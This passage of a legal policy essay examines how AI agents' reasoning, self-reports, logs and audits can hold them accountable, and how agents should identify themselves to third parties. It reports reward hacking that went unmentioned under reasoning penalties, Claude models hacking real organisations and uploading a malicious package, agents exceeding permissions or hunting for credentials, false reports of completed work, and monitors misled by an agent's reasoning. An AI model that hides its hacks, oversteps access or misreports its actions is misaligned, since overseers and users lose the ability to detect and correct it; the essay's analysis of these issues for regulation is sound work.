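Developers have been somewhat more optimistic. In its work on whether models can control their reasoning, OpenAI finds models' written reasoning generally easy to interpret and monitor today, but warns that this may not last. Anthropic's report for August 2026 relies partly on evidence that its models are bad at reasoning opaquely and at leaving things out of the text, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Mowshowitz thinks this is probably true for now but objects that the evidence comes from tests, which a model might recognise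 as such. Anthropic's report also covers events only up to mid-July.

Models from different companies also vary in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng (2026) observes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro can do this better than any other current model. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the test for this ability did not exist yet. A statute that relies on written reasoning should therefore require new tests for each version of a model, and for the kind of task the agent will do.

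### What happened when Google penalised the reasoning

If the scoring program used in training is given the reasoning as well as the answer, it may lower the model's score for admitting to a shortcut, and the developer may not notice. Google examined one such case, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the result as an example of why Google does not penalise that text.

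Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng quotes, describes how Google analysed a small training run for reward hacking. The run was not part of any production model. In reward hacking, a model earns a high score without properly doing the task, for example by rewriting a program's tests so that they always pass.

| What Google measured | Change over the training run |
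|---|---|
| Open discussion of shortcuts, by the frequency of hacking-related words | Fell 61% |
| Features of the solutions that go with hacking | Rose 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The model's solutions suggest that it cheated more under the penalty, even though mentions of cheating in its reasoning fell by more than half. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working.

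Suppose the model committed 1,000 hacks at the start, and the number grew in line with the features Google counted, to 1,260. Silent hacks would then have risen from 112 to 459, about four times as many, while hacks the model mentioned would have fallen by only a tenth, from 888 to 801. If that is roughly right, hacking-related words became less common mostly because the model wrote less about each hack or used other words for it, and anyone relying on a keyword search to monitor hacking would have been badly misled.

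Google also did a similar run in which the scoring program couldn't see the reasoning, and the model's talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the silence. The evidence is still one small run, and the effect could be larger or smaller in a full-sized production model.

Other companies have made the same mistake when training models that people use. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed the model's reasoning to scoring in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and an earlier, much smaller one had also affected Opus 4.6. OpenAI found that scoring programs had received the reasoning during some of the training of its own recent models.

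It is less clear that these accidents did harm. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis, which found no sign that the exposure had made its models harder to monitor. Exposing the reasoning to the scoring program may matter little if it rarely changes the score. In Google's run, the penalty targeted the same conduct that the model then stopped mentioning.

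Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, guesses that Anthropic's models put noticeably less of their reasoning in writing than OpenAI's do, and he suspects that an indirect effect of training contributes more to this than the accidents do. The models don't distinguish sharply between reasoning and answering, so training that polishes the answers may polish the reasoning too. Redwood Research adds that a new model could inherit the tendency if a developer starts its training with examples from an older one.

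### Why a disclosure duty should not punish the text

A legislature could repeat Google's accident on a much larger scale. Suppose a statute fined providers whenever an agent's reasoning contained a plan to favour a sponsor. A provider could avoid the fines by removing the bias or by removing the sentence that reveals it, and removing the sentence is easier. An engineer who selected only "compliant" reasoning for the next round of training would hide the bias in the same way without intending to, and might believe that the agent had improved.

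The duty should apply to conduct that people can establish without relying on the model's reasoning, such as buying the $450 record player without disclosing the commission. The reasoning can then serve as evidence of why it happened. OpenAI's confession training is similar in that it scores the confession separately from the answer.

That does not remove the problem, because a provider that expects its agents' reasoning to make it lose lawsuits still has a reason to want bland reasoning, or none. U.S. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 addresses a similar problem with repairs. An injured person can't use a company's later repair to prove that the company had been negligent, partly because companies might otherwise put off repairs. Excluding an agent's reasoning in the same way would go too far, since it may be the only evidence of the agent's motive. A statute has to allow the reasoning as evidence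 and also stop providers from sanitizing it.

### Opacity by choice

The technical difficulty is that nobody can be sure how well a model's written reasoning matches the computation behind it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* calls this the "black box" problem, in which people see a model's output but often can't understand the process that produced it. Users also face a non-technical obstacle, because the provider has the text and chooses not to show it to them.

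*Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025), a post from the Social Science Research Council, says that users typically see a sanitised summary of the reasoning. The post treats this as a decision about whether users and outside auditors will be able to interpret the system at all, not simply as a technical matter. Even when the reasoning is faithful, a summary can omit the most important sentence. If the agent writes "the instructions favour Seller B" and the summary reads "compared two offers and chose the better one", the user doesn't learn that the instructions favoured a seller.

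*Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of its first reasoning model, o1, gave three reasons for hiding the raw reasoning from users: user experience, competitive advantage and the company's wish to monitor the reasoning. OpenAI argued that the reasoning is useful for monitoring only if the company does not train it to please users or comply with policies, and it did not want to show the public such unfiltered text. A law that forced providers to display everything live would give them a strong motive to make the text presentable, and Google's run suggests what could follow. Competitive advantage is a weaker reason for withholding the text from a user whose money the agent has just spent.

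Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that people overstate technical opacity, since a company can disclose a good deal even about a system whose inner workings nobody understands. They focus on deliberate opacity, which companies and public bodies usually defend by saying that disclosure would give away trade secrets or help people game the system to win favourable decisions they don't deserve.

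Gaming can waste effort and make decisions less accurate, and exposing trade secrets can discourage innovation. But the party that warns of these harms also benefits from secrecy. Cofone and Strandburg treat those who build and use decision-making systems, including AI agents, as agents and the public as their principal. Secrecy can protect an honest company's invention or hide a system that its owner has tuned for its own benefit, and an outsider can't tell which. Cofone and Strandburg conclude that a decision-maker should not have the final say on what it discloses.

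One proposal is to look for signs of misalignment in the system's mistakes, such as errors that fall mainly in one direction or a strong disparity between social groups. Either sign would create a rebuttable presumption in favour of further disclosure, meaning the company would have to disclose more unless it could show a good reason not to.

The idea adapts well to AI agents. Suppose a shopping agent misses the best offer in 100 of 1,000 purchases, and sellers who pay the provider account for 30% of the listings. If those payments had not influenced the mistakes, around 30 of them should favour the paying sellers. If 85 do, the provider should have to explain why its agent's reasoning ought to stay secret. A single purchase could never support an inference of bias, because the result may be due to chance. The presumption therefore depends on somebody counting the mistakes, which an individual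 user can't do.

Cofone and Strandburg's argument needs adjusting because their principal is the public, while a user has a narrower and more direct claim. The user set the task, paid for it and bears the result. Cofone and Strandburg answer the secrecy arguments by varying how much a company discloses, when and to whom, and that answer still applies. Sellers might well game a shopping agent if they knew how it ranked listings, and a rival company could train its own model on a large collection of reasoning. Neither danger is great if one user reads the reasoning behind one completed purchase. Auditors could examine the full collection under a duty of confidentiality. A company can ordinarily tell everyone some facts, such as key design choices and the general character of the training data.

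### Choosing what to require

A drafter has several tools, and each of them handles a different part of the problem.

| Requirement | What it makes possible | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original reasoning | Someone can later look into why the agent acted | The text may contain private data |
| Bar training on the reasoning | The text stays more informative | Training on answers can still affect it |
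| Give principals access | A user can look into a purchase that seems wrong | Few will read it, and some will trust it too much |
| Give auditors access | Experts can run cue tests and compare many cases | They need to run the model, not only read saved text |
| Give courts access | A judge can test a claim of secrecy | It comes after the harm |

Keeping the reasoning text has to come first, because the other forms of access are useless if the text is gone. The duty to keep it should cover the original as well as the summary, and should last at least as long as the user can return the goods or bring a claim. A log of actions can show that the agent opened the $425 listing, and the saved reasoning may show how the agent assessed it.

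A bar on training should apply to the developer, since most deployers have no control over how a model learns. The drawback is that light training against bad reasoning can also improve conduct. Redwood Research's suggestions show that an inspector could enforce the bar by taking a training episode, changing only the reasoning and running the scoring program again. If the score changes by more than its normal variation, the program is using the reasoning. The inspector can also find large errors by reading samples of what the scoring program receives. If 8% of episodes were affected, a random sample of 100 would almost certainly include at least one. If 0.01% were affected, Redwood Research's upper limit for the earlier Opus 4.6 error, the chance would be about 1%, so the inspector would need the automated test. Redwood estimates that a reasonably reliable process would take a couple of person-weeks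 to set up, a small expense for a company that trains such models. Neither method would catch the indirect effect that Greenblatt describes.

Giving principals the reasoning on request seems better than sending it automatically. The reasoning behind one purchase may run to thousands of words, and a user who received it every time would soon ignore it. The provider should also have to state the model's results on cue tests in plain terms, for example: "In tests, this agent mentioned a seller's commission in 25% of the cases where the commission affected its choice." Without that figure, a user is likely to be too confident that anything the reasoning leaves out didn't affect the choice. Before sharing the reasoning, the provider could remove other people's confidential information, such as a rival bidder's offer, but should mark each removal.

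Auditors, unlike users, could run the record-player task 500 times with the commission in the system prompt and 500 times without it. If the agent buys from Seller B in 70% of the first group and 40% of the second, the commission affects its choice, whatever the agent writes. The auditors can then read the reasoning in the first group to learn how often a reader could have detected that influence. This requires access to the same model version, instructions and tools that the deployer uses, so a statute that gave auditors only saved text would prevent them from running the most informative test.

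Courts become involved when a user has suffered a loss and the provider resists disclosure. Cofone and Strandburg want judges to write tailored orders and to place the burden of proof on the party that claims secrecy. A judge could let the user's expert read the model's reasoning under a confidentiality order, which should address most concerns about rivals seeing it.

Providers may also stop producing readable reasoning, which would leave these rights with nothing to apply to. O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, insist that advances in capability must not come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise AI systems. Guan and colleagues report that a smaller model that reasons at greater length can match a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computing power overall. The extra computing power might be reasonable for an agent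 that moves a company's money, but excessive for one that orders groceries.

### What interpretability adds

Researchers can also study the internal calculations that produce a model's text. This work, called interpretability, can sometimes show that a written explanation is false. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a maths problem it could not solve, involving the cosine of a large number, along with an answer the user claimed to have found by hand. The model's written working looked like an ordinary calculation, but the researchers could see from its internal calculations that it had started from the user's answer and worked backwards to a value that would produce it.

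Evidence like this would be very useful in a dispute over whether a commission influenced an agent, because it does not depend on what the agent says. But Lindsey and colleagues said their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and tracing even a short prompt took a person a few hours. Methods have improved since, but the definition of misalignment in Anthropic's August 2026 report, which Mowshowitz quotes, still refers to "powerful interpretability tools that may not currently exist". For now, an auditor could reasonably use interpretability to check a few suspicious cases, but a provider should not be able to defend itself with an internal analysis that only its own staff can reproduce.

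## Checking reports against logs and audits

Confessions and written reasoning both come from the model, so someone who doubts the model needs other evidence. The mailbox showed that Ash had falsely reported an email as deleted, and it was good evidence because it was not something Ash had written.

An auditor tests a report by splitting it into claims and looking for a record of each. Suppose a shopping agent reports, "I compared five shops and bought the cheapest record player that could arrive this week." The log has searches at only three shops. One search returned a $425 record player with two-day delivery, but the agent bought one for $450. The auditor can reject the claims about the number of shops and the lowest price without asking the model anything.

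### What a log should hold

A log that records only the purchase would not have exposed that report. A more useful one has at least these entries:

| Entry | What to record | What it helps settle about the record player |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The full text, and whether it came from the user, the system prompt or another agent | Whether the deployer told the agent to favour a seller |
| Permission | The limits in force, and any approval with the message the user saw | Whether the user knew of the commission when agreeing |
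| Tool call | The exact request, including the text of any script the agent ran | Which shops the agent searched |
| Result | Everything that came back | Whether the $425 listing reached the model |
| Time | The time on a clock the agent can't change | Whether a warning came before the payment |
| Sub-agent | Which copy or which company's agent acted, and what started it | Which agent chose the seller |

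It is easy to lose track of where an instruction came from. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting in which an AI classifier, not the user, approves a coding agent's riskier actions. When one agent hands work to another, its instruction takes the place of the user's message, so everything the second agent does seems to have the user's authority. Anthropic's classifier therefore checks the task when the first agent delegates it, while it is still recognisable as that agent's own choice. An auditor can make the same check months later if the log records the source of each instruction.

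The deployer should normally keep the log, because it runs the software around the model. The agent must have no way to edit the log. In the *Agents of Chaos* experiments, one agent deleted its own files on an impostor's orders. The deployer may also be tempted to edit a log that reflects badly on it. To make such edits detectable, it could deposit a hash of the log with an outside party each day. A hash is a short code computed from the text, and it no longer matches if anyone alters the text. People who run an agent themselves, like the Meta researcher, have to keep their own log.

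The deployer should keep the log for as long as it keeps the written reasoning. The log may contain private emails and card details, which the deployer could delete early while keeping the list of actions for longer.

### What logs leave out

A log has no entry for a search the agent never ran, so the auditor in the example noticed the missing searches only because the report gave a number. If the agent had written "I compared several shops", three searches would have fit that claim. A duty to report should therefore require details that an auditor could disprove from a log.

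Logs also provide little evidence of motive. The entries would look the same whether an agent passed over the $425 listing because of the commission or by chance.

Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during hacking tests (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*). The prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic first concluded, largely from the models' written reasoning, that the models had believed their targets were simulated.

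In September Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. It had since restarted one model, Claude Mythos 5, from points in the saved transcript and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to reasoning biased towards continuing the task. The transcript alone could not have established this, but it let the researchers restart the model from those points, which a summary would not have done.

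### The checks at the other end of the connection

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argue that existing software already constrains AI agents, in some respects more strictly than the law constrains people. An agent affects the outside world mostly as a client, sending requests to servers, which are programs that other companies run. Each request has to follow the format the other company has published, called an application programming interface or API, and usually has to carry credentials tied to an account. The server can refuse the request, and can record it whether or not it does.

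In an example from Desai and Riedl, Marla, a historian, asks an agent to acquire references to an obscure theory and forgets to set a price limit. The agent finds a rare book and orders it for $24 million. The price is that high because two sellers' pricing programs have been bidding each other up. The shop's software contacts the card company's, which declines the charge because it exceeds Marla's credit limit. The agent then reports that it tried to buy the book and failed. If the purchase had been small enough to go through, Marla could have received an alert from her bank and disputed the charge. They add that shops can refuse requests from a company whose agents cause too many returns, so the company has a reason to reduce errors.

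A human agent who lacks authority can still sign a contract, and the law relies mostly on the threat of a penalty to prevent this. Desai and Riedl similarly argue that software required to inform its principal has "little room to disobey", unlike a human. The bank alert to Marla supports this, since it reaches her whether or not the agent mentions the purchase.

This is persuasive for limits that can be written as an amount or a list of permitted accounts, but much weaker for harm done within those limits. A bank that approves a $450 payment from a user with a $500 budget has worked properly, and it has no information about the $425 listing or the commission. Desai and Riedl recognise the problem in their version of the case, where an agent pays $350 for a phonograph available elsewhere for $300. For this harm, they propose training models in loyalty instead of relying on the architecture.

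Anthropic's internal incident log has more examples. One agent, asked to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a software project), issued a command to delete branches on the shared server. Another was refused access and began searching through files for other credentials. A third, told "cancel my job", tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's. A server would probably have accepted these requests if they came with valid credentials, but under agency law a working password does not amount to actual authority. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that technical controls can determine what an agent can reach without settling the authority under which it acts.

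The company affected by an agent's actions also has to notice them. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but 15 systems ran it. Of the three organisations that the models broke into, Anthropic had reached two by late July, and neither had detected anything.

Records kept by the parties an agent deals with are some of the best evidence an auditor can get, because neither the agent nor its deployer wrote them. If a bank statement shows a payment that is missing from the deployer's log, the log is incomplete. Matching the two records is easier if the agent shows outsiders an identifier.

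### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act will require logs only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, a page by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reproduces the requirement that logs help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after the system is on the market, and support monitoring of the system's operation.

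The Act leaves open most of what logs must contain. Bauer Group's *Record-Keeping*, a company's compliance guide, lists minimum entries such as the times of each use and the database searched, but the Act applies that list only to remote biometric identification. A provider of a high-risk agent would have to work out from the Act's three purposes for logging whether to record permissions or sub-agents.

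Providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Deployers have the same six-month minimum. Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, points out that the technical documentation must be kept for ten years.

None of these duties applies yet. An amendment that the European Union adopted in July 2026 sets the dates:

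- **2 December 2027** for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

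The amendment also lets the AI Office, part of the European Commission, order a company to keep any data the Office considers necessary for checking compliance. This power covers most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, along with AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. The Office generally has five years from an infringement to act. A company that deletes its logs after six months could therefore destroy evidence four and a half years before that deadline, and a later retention order could not recover it. A drafter who wants logs to support enforcement should make the retention period match the enforcement period. None of this would normally help the buyer of a record player, because a shopping agent is not on the high-risk lists.

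### Review by people

People often miss dangerous actions when they approve an agent's requests one at a time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and approved or refused the agent's requests. Once in each session, the software replaced an ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command, which the testers refused 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

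Anthropic was arguing for replacing these requests with its own classifier, and the testers had less at stake than real users because they weren't working on their own projects. But real users approve 97% of permission requests, which also suggests that many don't read them closely. They reject 39% of the plans that agents present, however. That is another reason to ask people only about a few consequential decisions. Auditors who read logs afterwards may also do better than the testers, since the requests don't interrupt their other work.

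People can't read every transcript. After the July disclosure, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan for signs of internet access reduced these to 9.2 million. Reading those at five minutes each would take one person about 400 years of full-time work, and some runs in the incidents lasted more than a day.

A reviewer's expertise also limits what a check can catch. Most people can judge whether $450 is too much for a record player, but few could tell from a log that a one-line command will erase a colleague's work. A specialised agent needs an auditor who knows both the trade and the software, and a small deployer may not have one.

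### Review by other AI systems

Anthropic had Claude read the 9.2 million transcripts. An AI reviewer is cheap enough to use at that volume, and boredom doesn't make it less accurate. In the experiment with testers, Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, and its block rate did not fall as sessions went on.

Other tests of the same product gave very different results. Anthropic had tested an earlier version on 52 real actions in which an agent exceeded its user's authorisation, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a separate test that varied how specific the user's request was and how much damage the agent could do.

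| Reviewer | What it had to catch | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers | 1,053 planted dangerous commands | 13.6% |
| Auto mode | The same commands | 89% |
| Auto mode, earlier version | 1,000 artificial data leaks | 94% |
| Auto mode, earlier version | 52 real unauthorised actions | 83% |
| Auto mode, in the test BestHub describes | 142 risky actions on routine software tasks | 19% |

The 83% comes from a small sample, so the true figure could plausibly be from 70% to 90%. The 19% is partly due to risky actions that never reached the classifier, because auto mode lets some kinds of action through unchecked. The classifier still missed 70% of the risky actions that did reach it. A deployer that advertises a detection rate should have to say what its monitor was meant to detect.

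In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. In one case, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The agent had made much the same mistake. An AI reviewer is least useful when it misreads an instruction in the same way as the agent, which seems more likely if both run on the same model.

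In the experiment with testers, the classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 commands. The testers stopped only 6 of those 116, but would have stopped about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's. Using both the classifier and the testers would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

An agent can also persuade its reviewer, so Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but none of the agent's own text. It doesn't receive the tool results either, because a web page may contain planted instructions. Including this material made the classifier worse at catching unauthorised actions. Later incidents support this design. Anthropic found that its new monitors that read written reasoning would have missed the PyPI attack, because the model's reasoning convinced them that the environment was simulated. The auto-mode classifiers would have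 blocked two of the three main incidents. An agent's written reasoning can help an investigator understand its motive but can also mislead a monitor, so a deployer should run one reviewer that reads it and another that doesn't.

AI monitors also need to be checked. A central difficulty, according to *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of such monitors, is the lack of fully verifiable data on which pieces of work contain misbehaviour. One substitute is to compare what the monitor flags with what people report. According to SecurityBrief, OpenAI ran a monitor on tens of millions of runs by its own coding agents over five months. The monitor raised moderate-severity alerts on about 1,000 conversations, many of them deliberate tests, and flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately. This is encouraging, but the comparison leaves out cases that neither the employees nor the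 monitor noticed.

Planted cases avoid that problem because the tester knows the right answer. Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work and withheld some of the attacks from Anthropic so that it could not tune its classifier to them. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the classifier's miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. A regulator could test a deployer's monitor the same way, but planted cases include only misconduct that somebody thought of.

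A monitor can also fail because nobody gives it the right records. Anthropic's July search missed a fourth break-in because it left out a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. The company found those transcripts only while gathering material for METR's independent investigation. An auditor should therefore start with a complete list of runs, perhaps by comparing the deployer's log with the bills from the company that hosts the model.

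### How many runs to audit

If 2% of an agent's runs hide misconduct and an auditor examines 100 at random, the chance that all 100 are clean is 0.98^100, or about 13%. The auditor therefore has about an 87% chance of finding at least one case.

That calculation assumes the reviewers recognise every case they see. If they recognise only 70%, each run has a 1.4% chance of producing a finding, and the chance of at least one finding in 100 runs is 1 − 0.986^100, or about 76%. For a 95% chance, the auditor would need 213 runs, compared with 149 if the reviewers recognised every case.

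The arithmetic depends on several other assumptions:

- The auditor picks the runs at random from a large number, and the deployer can't influence the choice.
- The logs are complete enough to reveal the misconduct.
- The reviewers' 70% applies to each case separately. If they always miss one kind of misconduct, auditing more runs won't help them find it.

An audit can show that a problem exists without finding most of the cases. If the agent completed 10,000 runs, about 200 of them hide misconduct, but a sample of 100 would contain only about two of those, so most of the affected users would still not know. Even if the reviewers miss nothing, a clean audit of 100 runs is consistent with a misconduct rate of up to about 3%.

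Random sampling is a poor way to find rare failures. Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs among 141,006. A random sample of 100 would have had a 0.4% chance of including even one, and a 95% chance would have required sampling about 55,000 runs. To find failures like these, an auditor has to search every run for warning signs, such as an unexpected internet connection, and then read the flagged runs.

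The auditor can then test the search by checking a random sample of the runs it cleared. The same method works for self-reports. In the earlier example of 1,000 runs, the agent reported no misconduct in 941, but it had hidden some in 10 of those. An auditor who examined 100 of the 941 at random would have about a two-in-three chance of including at least one of the 10. Checking only the runs in which the agent reported misconduct would find none of them.

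## Telling third parties that an AI agent is acting

Shops and banks keep some of the best records of an AI agent's conduct, but a shop often can't tell that an AI agent placed an order. It needs to know this because it may want to keep out bots that resell its stock. It also needs to know whom the agent is acting for, so that it has someone to pursue if a payment fails. Agency law has detailed rules about naming the principal, but they assume that the agent is a person.

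### What the seller knows about the buyer

Suppose a collector authorises a human agent to buy a record player. Under §§ 6.01 to 6.03 of the Restatement, who is a party to the contract depends on what the seller knows when the agent makes the deal.

| What the seller knows | The collector is | Parties to the contract |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer acts for the collector | A disclosed principal (§ 6.01) | The collector and the seller |
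| The buyer acts for someone, but not for whom | An unidentified principal (§ 6.02) | The collector, the seller and the buyer |
| Nothing about a principal | An undisclosed principal (§ 6.03) | The buyer and the seller, and also the collector unless the contract excludes it |

The buyer and seller can agree to change the buyer's liability. The chart in Open Casebook's *Undisclosed Principal* (2025) shows that, without such an agreement, a human agent usually escapes liability only by naming the principal. This gives agents a good reason to do so, and it leaves the seller with at least one known person to sue. Under the warranty of authority in Section 6.10, the seller can generally recover its loss from the buyer if the buyer had no authority to act for the collector, so the seller doesn't have to investigate every agent's authority.

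A seller can end up in a contract with a collector it has never heard of. Rasmusen (2004) explains this on efficiency grounds, by the principle that a loss should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. A buyer may also have honest reasons for secrecy. In the 1960s, Walt Disney's company bought land for its Florida resort through companies that hid its name, because sellers would have asked for more if they had known who was buying. But § 6.11 lets a seller cancel the contract if the agent falsely denied having a principal and the agent or principal had notice that the seller would have refused to deal with that principal.

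### When the buyer is software

Software cannot be a legal agent (Kleinberger 2011), so none of these rules applies directly to a shopping agent. This hardly matters in an ordinary online purchase, because the agent fills in the user's name, address and card number. The shop therefore knows who is buying and whom to charge, though it may not know that software chose the record player. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every American state has adopted, also lets software form a contract even if nobody reviewed what it did.

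The rules on undisclosed principals don't adequately protect a third party when an AI agent makes a promise before anyone has supplied a name or payment card. Suppose an agent agrees by chat to buy a record player, and the dealer agrees to repair it and hold it for a week. The dealer spends $60 on the repair and never hears from the buyer again. If a person had been typing, the dealer could sue that person, whether or not they were acting for someone else. Software cannot be a party to the contract and has no money, so its warranty of authority is worthless too. The dealer may have a good claim against the user but no way to find them.

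Riedl and Desai call this the disclosure problem. Computer scientists usually model an agent and the person who instructs it, and leave out the third party. Riedl and Desai give the example of a bot that books restaurant tables so that someone can resell the reservations. If the buyer doesn't turn up, the restaurant has an empty table and nobody to charge, except perhaps the bot's developer, if it can identify them.

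Riedl and Desai expect existing software to solve much of the problem, because a purchase request normally identifies the buyer or a bank that guarantees payment. That seems right for goods the buyer pays for immediately, but not for quotes, reservations or negotiations. They also suggest training models to treat disclosing the principal as part of honesty. Training alone would be fragile because, as they recognise, someone may instruct an agent to conceal its principal or lie about it.

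A statute could instead make the deployer a party to the contract whenever its agent fails to name the principal. The deployer would then have the same incentive as a human agent to disclose the principal. Perplexity, an AI company, once put itself in a similar position. *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter written for Amazon, states that Perplexity's "Buy with Pro" feature ordered goods for customers in 2024 through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Amazon could hold a known company responsible for those orders, but it complained that customers might have difficulty returning goods they had bought through someone else's account.

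### Apparent authority and the customer who sees one party

When an agent names its principal, a third party still can't tell from that whether the agent is authorized to make a given deal. Mik reports that DeMott thinks apparent authority could provide "anchor points for liability" in such cases. If a shop's sales bot offers a $50 discount that the shop never approved, the customer, who can't see the bot's instructions, could argue that the shop made the offer look genuine.

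Mik objects that many customers would see the shop and its bot as one party, as the tribunal did in *Moffatt*. The doctrine fits even less well when the software works in the background or when two AI agents deal with each other.

The objection is weaker for a user's shopping agent. A dealer who reads "I am an AI agent buying for Ana Silva" knows that the agent and Silva are separate parties. The notice can also state limits on the agent's authority. If it includes "I can't agree to subscriptions", the dealer can hardly claim to have believed that the agent could sign Silva up for one. Disclosure can therefore protect the user as well as the dealer.

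### How an agent can identify itself

A sentence in a chat works when a person reads it, but a web server needs a signal that software can process. The main options are these:

| Method | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Statement in a conversation | That the speaker is an AI, and for whom it acts | The third party has to take it on trust |
| User-agent string | Which program claims to be visiting | Anyone can copy another program's string |
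| Signed web request | Which company's agent sent the request | It need not show who the user is |
| Public registry | Which company answers for an identifier | It can't reveal an agent that hides its identifier |

A user-agent string is a line of text that a browser sends to a website to identify itself. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* explains why it is poor evidence. Many sites disable features for browsers they don't recognise, so browser makers imitate their rivals' strings. Chrome's string includes the names "Mozilla" and "Safari", and Vivaldi, a smaller browser, mostly sends Chrome's string. An AI browser may send Chrome's string to hide its agent from the site, or only to make pages display properly.

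A digital signature is harder to fake. The company signs each request with a secret key, and the site checks the signature with the matching public key. Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs its requests under a proposed open standard called Web Bot Auth. Cloudflare sells tools for managing bots, so it benefits if sites start checking signatures.

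Even with a signature, a small shop may not know whether an unfamiliar company is real. A registry could link the signing key to a legal name, an address and a contact for complaints. The registration requirement in Senator Warner's draft bill could be the basis for this registry. The repair dealer could then at least find the deployer, which could find the user. People who run their own agents are harder to cover, because requiring them to register would put their names on a public list. A site could instead ask an unregistered agent for a deposit before reserving anything for it.

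### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU AI Act contains the clearest general rule. Under its first paragraph, a provider whose AI system interacts directly with people must design the system so that they learn they are dealing with an AI. The duty does not apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, or to some law-enforcement systems. The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and a company that breaches it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

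An agent that phones a restaurant to book a table would ordinarily have to say that it is an AI. An agent that books through the restaurant's website probably wouldn't, because it interacts with a server and not directly with a person. The first paragraph doesn't require the agent to say whom it acts for, so the restaurant might know that it is talking to an AI but not whom to charge if nobody shows up.

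American state rules mostly protect consumers from businesses' bots:

- **California:** a law in force since 2019 prohibits using a bot online to mislead a person about its artificial identity, with the aim of deceiving them about the content of the communication to encourage a sale or influence a vote. A clear disclosure avoids liability.
- **Utah:** a business dealing with consumers must disclose that it is using generative AI if the customer clearly asks. Members of licensed professions have to volunteer this in certain high-risk interactions.
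- **Maine:** a 2025 law prohibits businesses from using a chatbot in a way that could make a reasonable consumer think it is human, unless they say clearly that it isn't.

A shopping agent reverses these roles, since the consumer brings the software and the business may mistake it for a person. California's law could apply in principle to an agent that poses as a human buyer, but someone would have to prove intent to deceive. Utah's and Maine's rules would rarely help the business.

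On 15 April 2025, the European Law Institute, a private association of lawyers, adopted model rules on digital assistants, intended as a legal framework for AI applications that consumers use to make contracts (*ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants*, 2025). The rules bind nobody unless a legislature enacts them or parties write them into a contract.

An earlier draft in *Algorithmic Contracts ADM Readiness Consumer Law* (2023), a presentation about the project, proposed giving consumers a right to use digital assistants and banning traders from designing websites to prevent their use. Such rules might protect a consumer whose agent identifies itself. Slides by Rodriguez de las Heras (2025), one of the project's leaders, list a separate set of principles that includes disclosing that decision-making is automated. Legislatures would benefit from considering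 the two ideas together, because a duty to disclose is much less attractive to consumers if shops can respond by turning their agents away.

The European Law Institute is working on standard contract terms for these transactions in a project that runs until March 2027 (*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*).

### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

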